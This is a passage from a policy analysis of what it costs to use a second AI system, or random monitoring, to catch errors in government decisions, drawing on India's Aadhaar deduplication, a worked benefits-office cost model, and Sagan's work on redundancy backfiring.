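The contracts made it difficult to enforce the suppliers' targets. UIDAI's main contractor, HCL Infosystems, had hired the three suppliers. UIDAI argued that its contract with HCL did not let it count payments for matching when calculating penalties, and that penalties for HCL's other failures had already reached the limit. In 2016 UIDAI had also agreed that HCL would waive the suppliers' penalties whenever UIDAI waived HCL's. So a supplier could lose future searches under the allocation formula, but it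 paid nothing for missing its targets. As in Arkansas, the agency measured performance but did not act on the results. By October 2020 UIDAI had signed direct contracts with three new suppliers, with penalties for poor matching.

The Comptroller and Auditor General of India recommended stricter targets for suppliers and better monitoring to "proactively identify" duplicate numbers. UIDAI accepted the recommendations. To find duplicates that the matching systems missed, this monitoring would have to include searches of the existing register, because a check on new applications cannot find a second number that UIDAI has already issued.

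### UIDAI's own matching system

UIDAI has since built its own matching system, Bharat ABIS, from open-source designs. It compares faces as well as fingerprints and irises. In *Towards Billion-scale Multi-modal Biometric Search*, Koner, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested it against the three commercial systems that Aadhaar uses, on 20 million records from a register of 1.55 billion.

The test used cases whose right answers people had checked by hand. Bharat ABIS made 35 false matches in 34,812 searches for people who were not in the test register, a rate of 0.1% against UIDAI's limit of 0.5%. It missed 18 of 37,835 known duplicates, or 0.05%, against a limit of 0.1%. Overall, its accuracy was at least comparable to that of the three commercial systems.

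The 0.05% comes from the paper's table of error counts. The captions of two charts in the paper give miss rates of 0.01% and 0.28% for the same register size and false match rate, with no explanation of the difference. The table's figure is the easiest to check because the table also gives the number of cases.

The miss rate rises with the size of the register. In the chart that shows 0.28% for 20 million records, it reaches 4% for 220 million at the same false match rate. UIDAI can reduce it to about 0.3% by accepting false matches in 0.5% of searches, but at a million applications a day, reviewers would have to reject 5,000 false matches a day. The full register is seven times larger than the one with 220 million records, and in May 2026 UIDAI was still working to extend the system to all of it.

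A fourth system could help find duplicates that the other three miss, especially because it also uses faces, which may still be recognisable in someone with worn fingerprints and cataracts. According to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *The Invisible Shield* (2026), UIDAI had completed "enhanced deduplication" for several states by February and expected to cover the whole country within months. If this means searching existing records again, the number of new duplicates, which the ministry did not publish, would help show how many the older systems had all missed.

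UIDAI also uses its fingerprint model for authentication, alongside a supplier's software. Koner and colleagues report that using both roughly halves the failure rate compared with the supplier's software alone. With more than 50 million such checks a day, millions more succeed. Older people and manual labourers, whose fingerprints are often worn, benefit most.

The software has to combine the two results itself instead of sending disagreements to a reviewer, because nobody can review 50 million fingerprints a day while people wait at a bank or a ration shop. If UIDAI accepted a fingerprint whenever either system recognised it, fewer genuine people would fail the check, but more impostors would pass. Koner and colleagues do not report how combining the systems affects the number of impostors who pass, which UIDAI would need to measure as well as the number of genuine people who fail.

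## What the two measures cost

A benefits office handles far fewer cases than India's identity register, but reviewers' time is still by far the largest expense of adding a second system.

### The bill for a second system

Suppose each of the office's two systems is wrong on 5% of claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The second system costs 10 cents a claim. Suppose also that a caseworker always decides disputed files correctly. Each takes about half an hour and costs $25.

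| Monthly expense | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running the second system | 100,000 claims | $10,000 |
| Deciding the disagreements | 4,750 files | $118,750 |
| Total | | $128,750 |

This comes to $1.29 a claim, 92% of it for review. The office finds 2,375 of the first system's errors, or 2.375 per 100 claims, at about $54 each. The second system is worth its cost if an average error does more than $54 of harm. A wrong refusal that leaves someone without $300 a week for six weeks does far more harm than that. The harm from a wrong payment is harder to value, because the money still reaches someone who may need it.

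If the office spent the same $128,750 on reviewing random files, caseworkers could read 5,150 and would find about 258 errors. That is about a ninth as many, and each error would cost $500 to find.

When both systems have the same error rate, the cost of exposing one error is

2R + c / (p(1 − p)(1 − r))

where R is the cost of a review, c is the cost of running the second system on one claim, p is the error rate and r is the error correlation. The first term is 2R because caseworkers read two disputed files for each error they find. The second term is the cost of all the runs divided by the number of errors exposed. With a correlation of 0.8, the office would expose only 950 errors, but each would cost $61, not much more than before. Correlation mainly affects how many errors the office can find, and has less effect on the price of each.

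If caseworkers are wrong on 4% of the disputed files, they correct 2,280 of the first system's errors but also replace 95 right answers with wrong ones. This leaves 2,185 fewer errors, at a cost of $59 per error avoided. If they are wrong on 20%, which is possible because disputed claims tend to be hard, the cost rises to $90.

Reviewers' mistakes do much more damage when the files are chosen at random, because most of those files are already correct. With the same 4% error rate, caseworkers would correct about 247 errors in the 5,150 random files and introduce about 196 new ones. That leaves a net gain of about 50 correct files, at $2,500 each. The office could have a senior caseworker check every reversal before it takes effect, which would add about 440 reviews.

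### Why cheaper models save little

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, the second system would cost less than a cent a claim after a year, and the total would fall from $1.29 to $1.20 a claim. If the second system were free, the total would still be $1.19.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, but finds that running the most advanced models is becoming 3 to 18 times more expensive. An office that always uses the newest model as its checker could therefore pay more each year. If each claim cost $1 to check, each exposed error would cost $92.

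Cheap AI could save more money by shortening the reviews. A model could collect the payslips, find where the two systems differ and show the caseworker the relevant pages. If this cuts a review from 30 minutes to 20, the office saves almost $40,000 a month, four times what it pays to run the second system. The model should not recommend an answer, though, because caseworkers may start to copy it.

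### Expenses outside the monthly bill

Before the second system decides its first claim, the office has to connect it to the case database, agree on the fields to compare and get security approval. In US federal agencies, that approval is called an authority to operate and can take months, according to Bracken (2026), in *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* Suppose this setup costs $600,000, spread over three years. In an office with 100,000 claims a month, the setup adds about $7 to the cost of each error the second system exposes. In an office with 2,000 claims a month, it adds about $350 per error, because the second system exposes only about 48 errors a month.

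A second supplier also receives information about the incomes and illnesses of 100,000 people a month. If each supplier has a 1% chance of a serious data breach in a year, using two suppliers nearly doubles the chance of a breach. The office can forbid the second supplier to keep the files, or send it only part of each file. But if the office leaves out the medical letter, it can't use the second system to check whether the first misread it.

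Disagreements also delay decisions. The 4,750 reviews take 2,375 hours a month, which requires 17 full-time caseworkers at 140 hours each. With staff shortages, the office might find only 12. They could decide 3,360 files a month, so after six months 8,340 people would be waiting, and a new disputed claim would take about two and a half months to decide. If 70% of claimants are eligible, most of those waiting are going without money the office owes them. An office that can't staff the reviews should run the second system on fewer claims.

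The logs of a second system are cheap to store, since they are mostly text. But the office then has more personal data to protect, and more records to search when a claimant or a court asks for them.

Monitoring costs much less than a second system. Deciding 400 randomly chosen claims again each month costs $10,000, at $25 each, and an analyst to look after the logs and charts might cost another $12,000. Together that is 22 cents for every claim the office decides. Proper investigations, with calls to claimants and employers, would cost more. The sample finds only about 20 errors a month, but it can reveal a fault that affects thousands of claims. Suppose a bad update doubles the error rate once a year, and monitoring reveals it a month sooner than complaints would have. The office avoids 5,000 wrong decisions for a yearly cost of $264,000, or $53 each, about the same as with the second system.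 If monitoring reveals it three months sooner, the cost is $18 each. The delay can be longer still, as in Michigan, where automated fraud findings went on for almost two years.

### When extra safeguards backfire

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that hiring more guards for nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. He gives three reasons, which also apply to other kinds of backup.

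An added part can fail in a way that disables all the others. Sagan's example, reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, is a jet whose engines sometimes catch fire and destroy the rest. He assumes that 40% of engine failures are of this kind. If each engine also had a 10% chance of failing, far worse than any real engine, and the plane could fly on one, it would be lost 10% of the time with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three. The third engine increases the risk of a destructive fire more than it reduces the risk of losing all power. Boeing used a similar analysis when it gave the 777 two engines.

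Adding a second system can stop payments that the first could have made alone. In the benefits office, this would happen if the software that compares the two systems' answers broke down and no claim could proceed without it. The office can avoid this by letting the first system process claims by itself during a breakdown and checking those claims afterwards.

Sagan's second reason is shirking, which means that people may check something less carefully when they know others will check it too. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, applies this to NASA's Genesis spacecraft. It crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman suspects that a smaller group would have noticed the mistake, but a single crash isn't enough evidence to establish that.

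The third is overcompensation, when people take more risks because they feel protected. Sagan explains the Challenger launch this way. Each joint in the shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber seals. Four senior managers dropped their support for a delay after an official reminded them of the second seal, but the cold had stiffened both. Other scholars blame pressure to launch or NASA's gradual acceptance of risk. A benefits office would overcompensate if it bought a second system and then let the first one decide claims involving irregular earnings, which caseworkers used to handle.

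Sagan's critics mostly accept that these things happen but dispute how much they matter. In Sagan's model of shirking, one guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Total protection peaks at 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, changed one assumption, so that each added guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. Protection then rises to about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly after that. No public data showed which version was closer to the truth, so Bunn proposed measuring the effect in the mock attacks that nuclear sites already use to test their guards.

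Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated all three of Sagan's mechanisms. Shared faults made security worse as the number of guards grew. Shirking wasted effort and made the shared faults more harmful. Overcompensation did not backfire by itself, but it left the site more vulnerable to shared faults. These results come from assumed numbers too. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short mathematical paper, shows that shirking alone can make a larger team less reliable, so the effect of shirking depends on the model. *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability* (Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema, 2004) concludes that a spare part usually reduces failures, though by less than managers expect.

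Bunn has the stronger argument, because whether a second system helps depends on how much less carefully caseworkers check, and an office can measure that. Adding a second AI system shouldn't affect the first if neither has access to the other's answers, but caseworkers might relax. In an earlier example, caseworkers who checked every answer caught 65% of the first system's errors and missed 1,750 a month. A second system exposes 2,375 errors and leaves 2,625 for the caseworkers to find. If they stay as careful as before, they miss about 920. The second system makes things worse only if their catch rate falls from 65% to below 33%. The office can check for this by planting cases with known errors before and after it adds the system.

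### Suppliers who rely on each other

Shirking can also be a deliberate choice. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) uses game theory to study a politician who decides how many agencies should do one task. The agencies have their own policy goals and choose how hard to work. Duplication can help the politician when no agency shares her goals. It helps less if even one agency has goals close to hers, and several agencies can then do worse than one because each leaves the work to the others. She may not need duplicates if she can take the task away from an agency that performs badly.

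Suppliers, unlike AI models, choose how much effort to make. If two suppliers get the same fee whatever their results, each can save money by testing less and relying on the other to reveal its mistakes. One remedy is UIDAI's practice of giving more searches to the more accurate supplier. Ting's last result suggests another, a contract the office can end quickly. This might discipline a single supplier as effectively as a rival would, but it would not show which of this month's claims are wrong.

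Ting treats duplication as a choice, while critics of government usually treat it as waste. Doran, in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, cites a 2011 GAO count of 82 federal programs to improve teacher quality and 47 for employment and job training. Doran blames congressional committees that have overlapping responsibilities and protect their own programs. Some legal scholars defend overlap when the stakes are high, because one program may work if another fails. For example, food stamps and a tax credit both relieve poverty.

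Duplication can also burden the people who deal with the government. Xiong, Wang and colleagues, in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, found that it was associated with higher compliance costs for contractors in Chinese public-private partnerships. Claimants would face a similar burden if each AI system required different documents.

A duplicate can fairly be called wasteful when nobody can say what it adds. The 82 teaching programs came about largely by accident, and no one compares their results case by case. A second AI system produces a monthly count of the errors it exposed and what they cost, which the office can also use to decide when to cancel the system. Doran's preferred reform would encourage Congress to design competing programs but discourage it from running them all. An office could do much the same by trying several systems silently on old claims and paying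 to keep only those that expose enough errors.

### When the systems give different reasons

Someone who loses a benefit is entitled to reasons, and two systems may supply conflicting ones. Suppose the first system refuses a claim because the claimant earns too much, while the second would pay it. A caseworker reads the file and finds that the earnings are low enough but the claimant resigned without good cause. The refusal notice should give the resignation as the reason, because the office is responsible for the decision and has to defend it on appeal. If the notice repeated the first system's reason, the claimant would gather payslips to disprove a finding the caseworker had already rejected.

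Voting makes this harder. Suppose a claimant must meet two conditions, and three systems judge them as follows:

| | Earnings below the limit | Good reason for leaving the job | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Second system | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Third system | Yes | Yes | Pay |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Refuse |

Two of the three systems refuse the claim, yet a majority finds that the claimant meets each condition. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox, a problem known from courts whose judges agree on an outcome for incompatible reasons. The office could not write an honest refusal notice, because whichever condition it cited, most of its systems find that the claimant meets it. It should have the systems vote on each condition separately, or send such claims to a caseworker.

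The second system's answer also stays in the log. A claimant whom the office refused will want to know that another of its systems recommended payment. Whether the office must disclose this depends on local law on evidence and access to records. An office that sees a disagreement and never reviews it will find its refusal harder to defend than if it had run only one system, even though the second answer doesn't prove an error. The caseworker should therefore end each review with a sentence or two on why they chose one answer over the other, and the $25 has to cover the time this takes.

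### What a shared platform can save

Small offices are the most likely to go without a second system because of the setup cost. Sharing a platform with other agencies can reduce that cost. The main American example is USAi, which the General Services Administration (GSA) opened to federal agencies in August 2025. Agencies can use models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through one connection, according to GSA's *Accelerating trusted SI adoption across government* ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", GSA's current term for AI). More than 25 agencies were using USAi by June 2026 (Bordoloi, 2026).

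Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, said in an October webinar that the platform handles "most of the boring work", meaning purchasing and testing. Without it, he said, agencies keep "solving the same problems over and over" in separate pilots. This is a good argument for sharing security reviews and connections to suppliers. If a platform cut the setup cost from $600,000 to $150,000, the office with 2,000 claims a month would pay about $142 per exposed error instead of about $405.

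The real saving is uncertain because GSA has not published the full price of USAi, which was free for its first year. Since September 2026 agencies have had to pay a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs", according to GSA's price list, *Buy SI*. An October copy of GSA's *Partnerships* stated that the agency was still setting the rates.

The price list also includes half-price ChatGPT for federal, state and local governments until December 2028 and 40% off Claude until January 2029. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reports that the Claude offer has no minimum purchase, so an agency can easily try a second system on a few thousand claims. But halving the price of a second system would save the benefits office only 5 cents of its $1.29. State agencies, which decide unemployment and Medicaid claims, can get these discounts, but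 only federal agencies can use USAi.

USAi makes it easier to choose between models than to compare their answers on live cases. GSA's *Drive strategic decisions with AI usage insights* describes shared tests of accuracy and safety, and live tracking of costs. It doesn't mention how often two models get the same case wrong, which a buyer of a second system most needs to know. An agency could measure this itself by sending the same past claims to two models through the shared connection. More help may come from an agreement GSA signed in March 2026 with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the work includes tools for measuring performance after deployment.

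A shared platform can become the kind of common fault Sagan described. If the connection fails, every model behind it becomes unavailable at once, and if the platform gives all the models the same faulty instruction, they may all make the same mistake. The platform may also be temporary. FedScoop reported that soon after USAi launched, GSA's AI chief, Zach Whitman, described it as support "for the immediate term" and expected the market to take over. An agency should keep its test claims and comparison software where it can use them without the platform.

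### Buying AI like pencils

Local governments usually have less expertise. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees in seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities could not build AI themselves. All of them bought it under the same rules they used for everything else, such as pencils and school buses.

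One of those rules lets staff skip much of the usual review when a purchase costs less than a set amount. The harm AI can do has little to do with its price, so the rule suits office supplies better than AI. Federal agencies can buy Google's Gemini through GSA's list for 47 cents per agency until February 2027. If a city got a similar offer, employees could start sending residents' files to a new supplier without anyone checking how it protects those files. The low price would also make it easy to add a second system without testing whether it makes the same errors as the first.

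Price limits also miss most of the cost. The benefits office pays its second supplier $10,000 a month, which the purchasing department sees. The other $118,750 is caseworkers' time, which appears in no contract. A city could approve the software as a small purchase and find out months later that it has no one to resolve disagreements between the systems. A request to buy a second system should therefore include the expected disagreement rate, based on a trial on old cases, and the number of staff needed to handle the disagreements.

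Employees also told Johnson and colleagues that they lacked leverage with AI suppliers and knew much less than the suppliers did about the products. A single city may be unable to make a supplier keep the version fixed or name the underlying model, but cities that buy together have a better chance. The interviews mostly covered larger cities, so smaller ones may have even less bargaining power.

### Other ways to spend the money

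Before it buys a second system, the office should ask what else the same money could do. The figures for the better system and the simpler rule in this table are only illustrations:

| Option | Fewer errors a month | Added monthly cost | Cost per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second system, with people deciding disagreements | 2,375 | $128,750 | $54 |
| More random review, with perfect reviewers | about 258 | $128,750 | $500 |
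| One better system, wrong on 3% of claims, for 50 cents more a claim | 2,000 | $50,000 | $25 |
| A simpler rule on irregular earnings | 3,100 | Depends on the rule | Unknown |

A better system is often the best purchase, because it prevents errors without creating files to review. The office could pay up to $1.29 more per claim for a system that was wrong on only 2.6% of claims and still do as well as it would with a second system. Such a system is hard to find, and strong results on general tests don't guarantee that a system will do well on a particular office's work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the group tried six models, including two of the strongest available, on its own work tasks, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Benefit claims are a different kind of work from Epoch AI's tasks, so the office should test any candidate by running it silently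 on its own claims.

An agency that buys a better system can still add a second one later. If both were wrong on 3% of claims, with the same correlation of 0.5, the second would expose about 1,455 errors at $57 each. There would be fewer errors to find, but reviewers would also have fewer disagreements to read.

More random review is worth paying for only for the information it provides. Reading flagged files is a cheaper way to correct errors. If one in four flagged files is wrong, as for underpayments in one of Young and colleagues' tests, each error costs $100 to find.

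Simpler rules can remove errors that every system shares. In an earlier example, the 10% of claims with irregular earnings had an error rate of 41% and produced 4,100 of the 5,000 monthly errors. If the legislature replaced the calculation with a fixed allowance, staff and software would no longer have to reconstruct each week's pay. If that cut the error rate on these claims to 10%, the office would make 3,100 fewer errors a month, including many that a second system would have missed. Claimants could also check their own payments more easily. But a fixed allowance would pay some people more and others less than an exact calculation would. The office usually can't change the law, but it can show the legislature which rule causes the errors.

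### Matching the safeguards to the stakes

Nuclear security is one model for deciding how much protection is enough. Regulators specify the attack that a site must be able to defeat. Bunn notes that US nuclear weapons facilities must prepare for a larger attack than power plants must. Some low-risk sites have no such requirement. Setting these levels is a political decision about how much operators should pay and how much risk the public should accept.

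A government could set levels for AI according to the harm an error does and how easily someone can undo it. These are possible levels, with the costs from the running example:

| Harm from an error | Example | Monitoring | Second system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible, and easy to correct | Sorting internal email | Record of versions, occasional spot checks | None |
| Up to about $50 | Answers to simple questions from the public | Planted questions every week, a small random sample | On a sample, or with an automatic vote |
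| More than about $50 | Refusing or cutting a benefit | Control charts, 400 random claims a month, extra samples of refusals and small groups | On refusals at least, with a person deciding disagreements |
| Severe or irreversible | Removing a child from a family | Review of every case and its outcome | As an extra check by a different method, with a person always deciding from the evidence |

The $50 boundary comes from the price of two reviews. If an error does less than $50 of harm, having caseworkers settle the disagreements costs more than it saves, however cheap the models become. A third system could settle them instead. If it ran on only the 4,750 disputed claims, the two extra systems would together cost about $10,500 a month. If it chose the right answer in 70% of disputes, the office would make 950 fewer errors overall, at about $11 per error avoided, though about 710 right answers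 would become wrong. That may be good enough for questions about opening hours.

The stakes can also differ among a single system's decisions. The benefits office could run its second system only on the 30,000 monthly refusals, 2,000 of which are wrong. If the second system performs as well on refusals as on other claims, caseworkers would read about 1,650 files and find 950 wrong refusals. This would cost about $44,000, a third of the cost of running the second system on every claim, or $47 for each wrong refusal found. The second system would no longer catch wrong payments, but the office can find some of those later in wage records.

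A system's level should change when its use or its error rate does. If an office starts using an email sorter to decide which claims get urgent attention, the sorter has more power over people, even though the software is the same. Conversely, if both claims systems improved until each was wrong on only 0.1% of claims, running the second would expose about 50 errors a month, at a cost of roughly $250 each. The office might then stop running the second system on every claim but keep the monthly random sample to detect whether the error rate rose again.
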